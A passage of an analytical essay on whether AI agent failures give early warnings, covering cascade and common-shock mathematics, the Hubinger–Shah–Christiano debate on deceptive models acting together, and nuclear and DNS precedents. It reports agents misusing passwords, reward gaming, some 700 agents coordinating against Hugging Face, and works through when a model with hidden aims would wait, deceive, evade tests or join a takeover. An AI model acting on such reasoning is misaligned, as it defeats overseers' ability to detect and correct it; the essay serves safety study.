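Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many other agents each affected agent affects in turn. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate this number, the branching ratio, by multiplying an agent's average number of connections by the chance that each connection passes the problem on. With six connections and a 10% chance, the ratio is 0.6. A cascade soon dies out if the ratio is below 1, but can reach a large part of the network if it is above 1.

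Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, add that agents can affect one another through persuasion as well as technical weaknesses. Under certain conditions, the ratios for the two routes are added together. If each is 0.6, the total is 1.2, so a developer that measured only the technical route would wrongly expect the cascade to die out.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that a group of agents can share a risk even if every agent runs a different model. This happens if the agents follow one another more closely when conditions are bad, as investors do in a panic. The result is purely mathematical, and they chose its numbers for illustration.

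Failures in a cascade come one after another, so there is some lead time, but it may be no longer than one agent takes to read another's message. People can cut connections that quickly if they have prepared to, but they cannot retrain a model in that time.

### Common training data

Common training data is harder to classify, because it can give models the same flaw without making them fail at the same time. Suppose a popular online guide recommends using the administrator's password whenever a permission check blocks a task, and the models of A, B and C have all learned from it. They share the flaw but still fail in March, June and September, because their customers ask for different things.

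Hammond and colleagues warn that homogeneity, the degree to which AI systems are alike, could lead to correlated failures, and they list overlapping training data among its sources. Suppose each of five models has a one-in-five chance of having a certain flaw, and a trigger, whose arrival doesn't depend on the training data, makes every model with the flaw fail at once. If the models acquired the flaw independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all learned from the same text, so that either all of them have the flaw or none does, the chance is one in five.

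Past staggered failures are therefore weak evidence that future failures will be staggered. CrowdStrike had sent out several updates of the new type without trouble before one crashed the computers. If A's, B's and C's models fail months apart in ordinary use, that shows only that nothing has yet triggered the flaw in all of them at once. An operating-system update like the one in the earlier example could still do so the next day. Models that choose when to act could fail together without an outside trigger.

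### Adding a common shock to the model

Marshall and Olkin's model of shared failure is easy to add to the earlier calculation of lead time. As before, n models each fail separately, on average f times a year, and other developers need a time R to respond. We now add shocks that make every model fail at once and arrive at random, on average c times a year.

All these events together occur at a rate of nf + c, so the chance that the first one is the shock is

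P(first event is the shock) = c / (nf + c).

For the warning to be usable, the first event has to be a separate failure, and then neither another separate failure nor a shock may occur during the response time:

P(usable warning) = nf / (nf + c) × exp(−((n − 1)f + c)R).

In the earlier example, five models each fail 0.2 times a year and the response time is three months. If a shock comes once every ten years on average (c = 0.1), the first factor is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the second is exp(−0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.80, so their product is about 0.73.

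| Shocks per year (c) | Chance that the first event is the shock | Chance of a usable warning | Same chance if the response were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how much developers could gain by responding faster. Without shocks, a fast enough response makes the warning almost certain to be usable. With one shock a year, even an instant response leaves only a one-half chance of a usable warning, because half the time the shock comes before any separate failure.

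The decline in the table is partly due to shocks adding to each model's total failure rate. With c at 0.1, each model fails 0.3 times a year instead of 0.2. If the total stays at 0.2, split evenly between separate failures and shocks, the chance of a usable warning is still only 0.74, and the chance that the shock comes first rises to 0.17.

Shared shocks also make the worst periods worse, as Nagaraj and Lee show for large groups of agents. Suppose a shock has a 1% chance of hitting in a given month and causes a loss of 100 units per agent. The expected loss is 1 unit per agent per month, but the average over the worst 5% of months is 100 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 20 units per agent, and adding more agents does not reduce it. If losses had the same average but hit each agent independently, a large group would lose close to 1 unit per agent even in a bad month.

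The rate c differs from r, the correlation between two models having the same flaw. Marshall and Olkin show that the correlation between the failure times of two parts is c / (2f + c), which is also the chance that the same shock causes both to fail. With f at 0.2, the correlation is 0.2 when c is 0.1 and about 0.71 when c is 1. If such shocks are rare enough, two models that are certain to share a flaw could still almost never fail at the same moment.

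A real trigger might affect three AI models out of five. Marshall and Olkin's full model allows for such partial shocks by giving each group of parts its own shock rate. Five AI models form 26 groups of two or more, so even a small industry would have 26 such rates to estimate.

Nobody has measured c for AI models. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that AI catastrophes have caused too few losses to estimate how strongly those losses are correlated, and that the only substitutes are comparable events such as cloud outages. These are poor substitutes here. Cloudflare's outage stopped several models from answering, which is little evidence of how often a shared event would make them misbehave.

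Developers might be able to estimate c indirectly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of several firms whose AI agents rely on the same software service. It calculates the rate of common losses by multiplying the rate of incidents by the chance that an incident disrupts the service for everyone. If agents caused ten incidents a year and one in 100 had this wider effect, c would be 0.1. If one in ten did, c would be 1. Developers could count incidents fairly soon, but they would need many of them to learn what share disrupts the service for everyone.

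### Keeping failures apart

Developers can make simultaneous failures less likely even without knowing c. After the July crash, CrowdStrike began releasing updates of this type in stages. Each update goes first to a small test group and then to increasingly larger groups. The company pauses after each stage to collect data and withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when to receive it. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually reached, and someone had stopped it before the next stage, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

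Gradual release works well for crashes, which show at once, but less well for rare misbehaviour. The intrusions in Anthropic's first review occurred in about one run in 23,500. If a problem were that rare, a first group of customers that completed 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of seeing it. A developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance, and waiting for them could delay a release by weeks.

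The delay is most harmful for security repairs. CrowdStrike designed these updates to respond to new attacks "at operational speed", and every extra stage leaves some customers unprotected for longer. If a repair goes to four groups one day apart, the last group waits three days, and attackers may meanwhile work out the weakness from the repair. B would face the same problem with a filter against a harmful input that was already spreading. A slow release would limit the damage from a faulty filter but let the input spread further. A sensible compromise might be to release urgent repairs in stages of about an hour, which is long enough to catch a crash, and to allow much more time for changes to a model's behaviour.

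Developers could also adopt new versions of shared software at different times. If A installs a new version in the first week of the month and B in the third, B has two weeks to learn from any problems A has. But during those weeks B keeps running an old version that may have known security holes. Each company would also prefer to go last, and if they all wait, none of them will find out what problems the new version has.

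Using different suppliers reduces the number of models that a single faulty component can reach. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying both the agents and the models they run on. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that two services may run on the same model, in which case a customer who switches between them is exposed to the same errors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a faulty change to one model immediately affects every firm that has deployed it. Customers who want model diversity therefore need to ask which model each product uses.

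Diversity also costs money, because companies that share a model or service share the cost of developing it. And some alternatives may be worse. In FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards, two of four leading models were far easier to misuse than the other two. If a firm spread its work across all four, its models would have fewer failures in common, but the firm would have more weak points.

Using different suppliers would not stop a cascade between agents that rely on one another's output. To stop one, firms have to limit the connections between agents, which removes some of the benefit of using them. For example, B's customer could have a person check every order that depends on another model's work, but it bought the model to avoid such checks.

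## Would models that hide their aims fail one at a time?

The estimates of lead time assumed that flaws show up at random times. For example, A's model failed in March because one of its customers happened to run short of disk space that month. A model that hid its aims could choose when to fail, and the rates f and c would then no longer predict the timing, because they describe random events.

Suppose training has left the models of A, B and C with an aim that nobody intended, such as gaining control of as many computers as possible. Each model can predict that its developer will retrain it if it misbehaves. When a permission check blocks the deletion in March, A's model now stops and asks the customer what to do, because misusing a password would get it retrained before it had a chance at something more valuable. The sales records survive, but B and C get no warning, and the flaw stays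 hidden in all three models until one of them expects to gain by acting on it.

A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim. None of the 2026 incidents clearly fits this description. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The arguments about deceptive models are therefore mostly theoretical.

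### Why similar models might act together

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), Evan Hubinger argued from five premises that deceptive models would probably all act at once. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI systems become capable enough to transform the world. According to the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Hubinger then worked, he claimed that the first systems with general, human-like abilities are likely to be very similar to each other.

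1. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it. A developer that has trained one can therefore run many copies and adapt them to new jobs by fine-tuning, a relatively short round of further training.
2. Most other organisations will buy or license that system, because building their own would cost too much.
3. The few that do build their own, such as a state that does not want to depend on another state's AI, will follow the same recipe, because a failed training run is very expensive.
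4. Developers will build later systems with the help of the first one, or at least with the same methods, so the later systems will resemble it in alignment.
5. Developers that take more risks will arrive later, when their systems are too far behind the leaders to be very dangerous.

Hubinger concludes that the systems in use will all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. Such similar systems could easily coordinate. If the first one was deceptive and its developer missed this during training, all the systems could wait and then act at once, on a scale from which people could not recover. There would be no warning shot, so the developer would have to align the first system correctly. The argument does not depend on sudden progress or a single dominant company. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that AI will improve gradually, with many organisations building it, and that the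 systems will still be alike in structure and alignment.

The AI industry of 2026 fits some of these premises better than others. Most leading models share a basic design, but several companies train their own models instead of licensing a rival's. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough to matter.

The third premise also has a gap, because a developer could copy the recipe but put less effort into alignment if good everyday performance did not depend on it. Hubinger replied that copying the existing alignment strategy would be the easiest and most cautious choice. In FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards, two of the four leading developers had not matched defences that the others already used, which counts against his reply. But the comparison tested resistance to misuse, and developers may take more care over their models' aims.

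Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, supported the premise by arguing that rivals in the same contest have historically tended to adopt similar designs. Almost all fighter planes were cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second. The comparison depends on what one counts. Vehicles as a whole vary enormously, and the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb in parallel because its scientists were not sure which would work better. Similar designs can also have different faults.

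### Alike in what respect?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that "homogeneous" means little unless one specifies how the systems are alike. He expected them to share learning algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, because companies would adapt them to very different jobs. He thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning, so similar algorithms would not be enough to make systems similarly aligned. He still expected most systems to be about equally aligned, because people would work to align them.

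According to Hubinger, once a system is general enough to do everything people want from it, fine-tuning stops changing its underlying aim and only directs it to a particular task. Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, a language model that developers were already fine-tuning for different tasks. Hubinger thought, with some uncertainty, that it would become true once systems were fairly coherent "mesa-optimisers", which have acquired a goal through training and search for ways to achieve it. Shah doubted that systems would develop in this way.

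Later experiments support Shah's view of the effects of fine-tuning. In experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, narrow further training led to bad behaviour elsewhere. In another case, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a simulated Hugging Face after Anthropic had trained it on flawed exercises. But these experiments measured visible behaviour in models that may have no coherent goal, so they do not settle what fine-tuning would do to the systems Hubinger had in mind.

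Shah also doubted that similar systems would coordinate easily. People are very alike in structure, yet they often fail to cooperate. Even exact copies can want incompatible things, for example if each wants to be the copy that keeps running. Hubinger accepted that AI systems might have preferences of this kind, but expected them to vary much less than people do.

For A, B and C, the answer depends on whether separate training runs would produce the same unintended aim. Hubinger gives four reasons to expect similar aims, but three apply mainly within one developer's family of models: copies of a system have the same aim, fine-tuning tends to preserve it, and a misaligned system that helps to build its successor can pass on its aim. The fourth covers separate developers. If they use the same basic training process, it will tend to favour the same simple substitutes for the intended aim, so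 their models will go wrong in similar ways.

In the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues, the most common fault was a wrong formula for a circle. This fits the idea loosely, because different AI systems had replaced the problem with the same easier one. But failures were not positively correlated in about a third of the pairs from different agent systems. A wrong formula is also far simpler than an aim, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often two models would acquire the same aim.

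### Five possible warnings

Shah listed five ways people might still get a warning about deception. The table gives Hubinger's view of how homogeneity would affect each.

| Route to a warning | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people | Unsure, but would not call it a warning shot for deception, because it does not demonstrate a deceptive model |
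| A misaligned but incompetent system carries out a deceptive plan, and people catch it | Less likely, because either all the systems act or none does, and a joint attempt is harder to bungle |
| A competent, misaligned system faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail | Less likely, because the replacement will probably have similar goals, so the old system loses little by giving way |
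| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | No effect, but this is not a warning shot, because the system has done no harm |
| Another AI system demonstrates it | Less likely, as Shah himself agreed |

Hubinger and Shah disagree about the first and fourth routes largely because they define "warning shot" differently. Hubinger counts an event as a warning shot only if a model in real use causes obvious harm. He compares a laboratory finding to studying reactor meltdowns in a lab, which is different from having Chernobyl as an example. Shah counts anything that could create a consensus among experts, including a problem that a developer catches in training.

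Warning shots in Shah's broader sense, which includes laboratory findings, are more useful to B. If A finds a deceptive model in its laboratory and publishes the evidence, B can search its own model just as well as it could after a disaster. Hubinger agreed that homogeneity would not make such findings less likely. But a laboratory finding is a warning shot only if it changes what people do, and developers who dismiss it as artificial will carry on as before.

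Shah later quantified his expectations. He assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps, and that people would not have solved the problem by the time systems that could deliberately cause a given level of damage were doing a significant amount of work.

| Severity of the warning | One of Shah's examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation and trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
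| Comparable to acts that the law punishes | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | A system blows up a building and hides the plan from its users and designers | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

These are guesses by one researcher, Shah, who described some of his own examples as implausible. The intrusions of 2026 probably matched the severity described in the second row. They do not confirm his estimate, because he had deliberate deceit in mind and Anthropic found none in the cases it examined.

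### Which ability comes first

Shah argued that warnings would fail to appear only if AI systems jumped suddenly from being barely able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover. Kokotajlo disagreed. He distinguished three abilities that could all improve gradually: deceiving people, judging whether a takeover would succeed, and taking over the world. If the first two matured before the third, a system would not attempt a takeover until it was likely to succeed, so people would probably see no failed attempts beforehand.

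Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. A ship's captain may get no warning, even though discontent grows slowly, because the crew keep quiet until enough of them are ready to act.

Shah replied that people constantly deceive one another without waiting until they can take over the world. He expected AI systems to do the same, for instance by tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo thought a system with long-term goals would usually avoid this, since the company would shut the system down and try to recover the money. He agreed that a system might take the risk if it wanted something it could get quickly.

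Shah eventually accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but he did not think this was very informative about the future. Kokotajlo thought it was, because he expected small warnings to make people only moderately more careful. They therefore disagree partly about how developers would respond to small failures. If developers respond strongly to those, they don't need a large one to warn them.

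A rough calculation shows when a hidden aim would lead a model to act. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the model, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continued good behaviour is worth s, because it keeps the model's later chances open. The model gains by acting if its chance of success, p, satisfies

100p > s.

If s is 60, the model waits until its chance of success exceeds 60%. If its developer plans to replace it next week with a model that has different aims, good behaviour is worth much less to it. s might fall to perhaps 5, and the model would then act at any chance above 5%. Most attempts at such odds would fail, and the failures would warn people. But if the replacement shared the model's aims, s would stay near 60 and the old model would accept being replaced. This is Hubinger's reply to the third route.

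A model can also misjudge its chances of success. If several different models estimate their chances independently, the first to act will tend to be the one that overestimates most, so its attempt is more likely to fail than it expects. Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Suppose each of five models has a one-in-ten chance of overestimating badly enough to act too early. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts too early is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. If either all five make the same error or none does, the chance is 0.10, and all five then act at once.

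The longer good safeguards prevent or deter early attempts, the more capable the models may be when one finally gets through. If a developer has seen no attempts for years, its model could be well-behaved, or it could be waiting for a better chance to act on hidden aims.

Current models sometimes misjudge their circumstances. In its 2026 incident, Mythos 5 hardly ever recognised real systems as real while pursuing its task. But recognising what is real is a different skill from estimating whether a plan would succeed, so this evidence does not show whether a model with a hidden aim would act too early.

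### Two ways for things to stay as they are

Hubinger's argument relies on models being alike. Paul Christiano makes a more general version of it in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Few people in that future understand these activities in detail. Christiano thinks that one system behaving badly is not generally a problem, because other systems will oppose it or report it to people. The danger is that the most capable systems all have the same flaw and a takeover becomes possible for all of them at the same time.

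Christiano describes two equilibria, situations where no system can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In one, every system behaves well because it expects the others to behave well and to crush any that does not. In the other, each system joins the takeover because it expects the others to join. He compares them to the conditions before and during a revolt or coup.

Suppose ten systems have a hidden aim and a takeover needs six of them. A system that expects to act alone also expects to fail, so it behaves well. One that expects the other nine to act would gain by joining. The systems have the same aims and abilities in both cases and differ only in what they expect the others to do. Years of good behaviour therefore show only that the systems have not expected a takeover to succeed.

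The fewer systems a takeover needs, the less stable the peaceful equilibrium is. If it needs nine out of ten, a single misbehaving system will probably be on its own, but if two are enough, the first to act only has to persuade one other. Christiano thinks three kinds of event could move the systems from one equilibrium to the other.

- An outside shock can weaken people's control. In a war, for example, people would find it harder to notice strange behaviour and to respond.
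- A cascade can start when a few systems decide that a takeover will probably succeed. As they begin to act strangely, success looks more likely to the rest, and more of them join.
- Systems can signal to one another deliberately that the time has come, as people do in a revolt.

The outside events in the previous section cause joint failures only if several models make the same mistake. Models that hide their aims need only draw the same conclusion from an event to fail together, such as a news report that a government has lost control of its networks.

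A small example shows how the first failure could stay isolated or spread. Five models have a hidden aim, and each joins a takeover once it sees a certain number of others acting. A model whose number is 0 acts without waiting for anyone.

| Others each model must see acting | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Nobody acts |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | One model acts, and the rest join one after another |
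| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | One model acts, and nobody joins |

The third row shows the warning that developers hope for. It differs from the second row in only one model's number, and developers could not see these numbers. A public event can also change the numbers. If a crisis lowered every number in the third row by one, except the 0, the first model's action would prompt two more to act, and those three would prompt the others. In the first row, an event that lowered every number to 0 would make all five models act at once, with no lead time.

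Christiano calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts the likelihood of such outcomes at tens of per cent. He thinks that if the danger is real, researchers have a very good chance of producing fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory, though people would need some imagination to connect them to systems in everyday use.

### What models learn from the repair of small failures

Some models with unintended aims would reveal themselves early. For example, a model whose only aim was to control one computer for 30 seconds would take the first opportunity to do so. Christiano thinks such small, local failures could be a great source of evidence, but he worries about what developers would do next.

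The obvious response is to train the model not to repeat the behaviour. The model could then learn to avoid all bad behaviour, or only the kind that people can notice and correct. Both lessons fit the training examples equally well, and Christiano says it is unclear which one the model would learn. He calls the risk "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct". At worst, the model would learn that bad behaviour has to be on a much larger scale to escape correction.

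B would face this problem after any warning from A. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim. It trains the model on cases like the lost sales records, and the model then passes every test of that kind. A model with no hidden aim would be certain to pass, but so would one that had a hidden aim and had learned to avoid small offences, so the chance is still 10%. The training has also removed the small failures that might later have alerted B and other developers.

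In February 2026, Anthropic undid the training that had taught Mythos Preview to game its rewards. Removing the cause of a failure in this way is partly safer than punishing each instance, because it puts less pressure on the model to hide the failure. B can do the same only if it knows which part of its own training caused the flaw.

Larger failures pose the same difficulty. Christiano imagines AI systems taking over a country and hopes that developers would not use the event as one more training example of what to avoid. He would be surprised by a warning that clear, and expects smaller, stranger events, such as a system disabling its own server for no obvious reason. He does not think the industry is on course to stop even if a model threatened to kill a user's family.

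### What diversity changes

If A's, B's and C's models had different hidden aims, they would have less reason to act together, because a successful takeover would leave them competing for control. They would also find it harder to trust one another. Systems with similar designs may find it easier to check each other's intentions, and are more likely to agree on what makes a fair bargain.

Rivalry also makes waiting riskier for a model. A's model might expect B's to act first, or expect A to replace it with a model that has different aims. Either expectation would lower s, the value of good behaviour, and could push the model into an attempt that is unlikely to succeed. This makes an early, survivable failure more likely, but nobody could be sure in advance that it would be survivable, because even a failed attempt by a very capable model could do great damage.

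Diversity would be most useful if some models had hidden aims and others didn't. If B's model was well aligned, it could report or oppose what A's model was doing, which is Shah's fifth route. How likely this is depends on r, the correlation between models' flaws, which nobody has measured for serious misalignment.

Models with different aims could still act together, however. People with little in common have often fought on the same side and quarrelled after winning, and Kokotajlo pointed out that members of a faction can have wildly different goals and still cooperate for a time. Models that would all gain from weaker human control could see the same moment as a good time to act. They would not need to exchange messages or share a design, because each could observe a public event, such as the start of a war, and expect the others to see it as an opportunity too.

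Diversity thus seems to help most when joint action has slow causes, such as shared aims and trust, and least when every model can see the same dramatic event. It makes a warning more likely, but developers cannot count on getting one.

### Joint action in the Hugging Face attack

According to METR's August 26 account, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents acted together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

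This supports part of Hubinger's argument. Large numbers of agents from one developer can coordinate without being asked, and these agents ran on models far less capable than the ones he was writing about. Anyone counting failures should also treat the attack as one event, because the agents were in contact and did not decide independently.

Other features of the attack fit his argument poorly. The agents attacked while people could still respond, and Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. The agents' apparent goal was limited to the test, so the episode was closer to Christiano's small, local failures than to a planned takeover. About 500 agents did not join, so even agents from a single developer did not all act alike, although some may have had no opportunity to join or been busy with other tasks.

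METR's findings provide no direct evidence about models from different developers. Claude or Gemini agents in the same environment might have joined, ignored the messages or reported them. In the closest real case, OpenAI's model took over an access token from Anthropic's model during the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, but nothing suggests that the two models had a common plan.

### Awareness of being tested

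A model that waits for the right moment has to tell tests from real use, so measuring this ability helps show whether it could wait. Claude Mythos 5.2 often says it suspects it is in a test, but an honest model may also remark that a situation looks artificial, so this is not evidence of a hidden aim. The measure counts only suspicions that a model states.

A model that acts on a hidden aim only in real use can reveal that aim by mistaking a test for real use. Suppose it makes this mistake in one test out of 100. In 500 independent tests, the chance that it reveals its aim at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If it makes the mistake only once in 10,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. In the 2026 incidents, models mostly made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. A deceptive model that did this would behave well even when it had a real opportunity to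 act on its aim, so its mistake would give developers no warning.

Separate developers could improve these odds by pooling their results. If five models shared the hidden aim and each mistook one test in 10,000 for reality, 500 tests on each would give about a 22% chance that at least one model revealed it, provided their mistakes were independent. If exactly the same tests fooled all five, the chance would remain at 5%. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude models, so they cannot show which case is closer to the truth. Developers could find out by giving all their models the same tests and recording which tests each model mistook for reality.

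## Do developers pass on warnings and act on them?

Rival developers would have to tell one another about weaknesses in their own models to pool test results. Companies in other industries have also had to decide whether to share information about flaws. In the late 1970s, nuclear engineers recognised a dangerous flaw, but nobody told the plants that had it. In 2008, makers of internet software worked together to fix a shared flaw before any known attack.

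### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and water escaped through it. The pressure fell, but the water level in the tank rose. Operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the system had plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency pumps that were refilling it. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the incident had no serious consequences. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

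On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators believed it had closed because a control-room light showed that the signal to close it had been sent. Water escaped for more than two hours. The operators again trusted the water level reading and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which uncovered much of the core and badly damaged it. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut the flow.

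People in three organisations had seen the danger more than ten months earlier.

| Date | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An official at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC told no plants |
| About February 1978 | A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators | The request got lost inside the company |
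| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis | The company took nine months to reply and told no customers |

A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had also written that the same event at full power would quite possibly, or even probably, have uncovered the core. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers about those failures either.

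The lead time was 18 months, which should have been ample for a repair that was mainly better instructions. But the response never came, as in the version of the invented case where A tells nobody about the lost sales records.

A notice might not have been enough, however. At Three Mile Island, according to the Kemeny Commission, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right person, and the reviewer in the training department often didn't read them for several months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. If each delay had lasted four months and the reviewer had read the summary just after the yearly class, operators would have heard about a February 1978 notice 20 months later, but the accident happened after 13. An urgent notice would presumably have reached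 them sooner, but a warning can reach a company without reaching the people who need it. After the accident, US utilities set up their own institute to collect and circulate such reports.

### The name-server flaw of 2008

A name server looks up the numerical address for a website's name and stores the answer to reuse. If an attacker's forged answer arrives before the real one, the server may store the forgery and send its users to the wrong site. To prevent this, the server puts a random number in each question and accepts only answers that repeat it. An attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average to match a 16-bit number, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The center collects reports of security flaws and passes them to the companies concerned.

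Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky accidentally discovered that such attacks were far more practical than most people had thought. The fix was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for network traffic, so that an attacker has to guess the port as well. With at most about 64,500 usable ports, the average number of guesses needed rises to roughly two billion.

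Kaminsky said in InternetNews' *DNS at Risk From Multivendor Cache Poisoning* that he found the same bug in vendor after vendor. ISC, which maintains the widely used name-server program BIND, attributes the weakness to the protocol itself in its notice *CVE-2008-1447* (2008). Every name-server program follows the protocol's rules, so the protocol was the shared cause.

The dates below come mainly from DNS-OARC, an association of name-server operators, and from the CERT Coordination Center's list of vendors.

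| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 31 | Researchers meet at Microsoft to discuss the flaw |
| April 14 to May 5 | Most of the large vendors receive notice, starting with Microsoft |
| July 8 | Almost all vendors release repairs together, without details of the attack |
| July 21 | The details leak after someone guesses them on a blog |
| July 23 | Working attack code appears |
| July 30 | The press reports an attack on an AT&T name server |
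| August 7 | Kaminsky explains the flaw at a conference |

Sixteen researchers attended the March meeting and agreed that only a coordinated release would work, according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008). Microsoft then had 85 days to prepare, and the vendors told on May 5 had 64. A vendor that started only when the news became public would have had about two weeks before attack code appeared. The makers of dnsmasq, a small program that turned out to have the flaw, were nearly in that position, because they received notice on July 9, the day after the other vendors released their patches.

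The vendor list has 91 entries. Nearly 40 vendors had the flaw, ten reported that they did not, and most of the others have no recorded status. These figures overstate how many separately written programs shared the flaw, since many of the vendors shipped BIND. The list is still valuable because it includes negative results, which nobody collects systematically for AI models. Two vendors, Force10 and NEC, initially believed their products were safe and later found that some were not, so B should be prepared to check its model again as A's diagnosis improves.

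Some programs needed no repair because they already used random ports. Daniel Bernstein had built them into his name server, djbdns, in 2000, and PowerDNS had used them since April 2006. Schneier explains in *The DNS Vulnerability* that Bernstein had recognised a general class of attacks and chosen a design that would make all of them harder, though he had not discovered Kaminsky's attack. B could similarly keep passwords off every machine its model uses, whether or not any model has ever misused one.

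The protection was not complete. In *Dan Kaminsky*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, PowerDNS's developer recalled an attack that had defeated random ports after ten hours. He also complained that another participant had said he would block a draft standard on the subject until after Kaminsky's announcement. Secrecy had a drawback even in this successful case, because a public standard might have alerted vendors whom nobody had notified privately.

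### Why one warning worked

In 2008 a coordinator had the job of telling vendors, and the vendors had agreed on a release date. A vendor that missed the date would have left its customers exposed while other vendors' customers were safe. After Davis-Besse, both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated, but neither passed the lesson on to the plants. Both repairs were simple, and experts understood both dangers well in advance, so neither of these factors explains the difference.

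In the name-server case, most vendors went years without acting on the warnings. Random ports had been available since 2000, and researchers had published articles on weaknesses in the protocol, but these vendors kept their ports fixed until Kaminsky showed that an attack was practical. A convincing demonstration therefore seems to matter as well as a coordinator. The Davis-Besse engineers had no such demonstration, only an argument about what would have happened at full power.

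Two cases can't show which factor mattered more, and people remember them partly because one went so badly and the other so well. The comparison also fits some AI flaws better than others. Closing Irregular's open internet connection was like the name-server repair, because everyone affected could make the same small change. A's training fault is harder to fix, because B would have to work out its own repair and might not know whether it had succeeded.

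### Do people recognise a warning shot?

A warning may change nothing even when people receive it. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023 and that threatened some users. Some people saw this as a sign of danger. Others found it funny because Sydney could not carry out its threats, and treated it as a bug that Microsoft could easily patch.

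Gwern argues that people will usually dismiss warning shots. By definition, nothing terrible follows a warning shot, so the event will tend to look clumsy or harmless, and anyone with a reason to continue can call it minor. After several such events, people get used to them and may even cite the lack of disaster as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. A promise to worry once there is a warning shot therefore commits a person to nothing, because they still decide which events count as one.

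The usual definition of a warning shot requires that it change what people do, so nobody can tell at the time whether a failure counts as one.

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both start with a 20% belief that a class of models is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a near miss has an 80% chance of occurring in a given year, and half of near misses end harmlessly. If it is safe, the chance is 20% and all near misses end harmlessly. A harmless near miss therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the dangerous case and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the safe one. Because it is twice as likely in the dangerous case, belief should rise from 20% to 33%. Someone who considers only the harmless ending compares 0.5 with 1 and mistakenly lowers their belief to 11%, because they ignore the evidence from the near miss itself.

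Davis-Besse supports part of Gwern's argument, because the incident ended harmlessly and was easy to dismiss. But people in three organisations drew the right conclusion from it, and the warning failed because their organisations did not act. The response to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement is evidence against the stronger claim that warnings are always ignored. Anthropic searched its records within two days, although it had earlier treated milder signs in its own models as less serious than it now considers them. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, so it may not be a warning shot in Gwern's sense.

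Public reports of one model's failure could also become a shared cause of similar failures in later models, unless developers remove the reports from the training data. Models from other developers have produced Sydney-like characters, most strikingly an early version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been through post-training. Gwern attributes this to conversations with Sydney and articles about it in the models' training data. The evidence consists of samples that users posted, but the mechanism is plausible.

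### Can preparation help?
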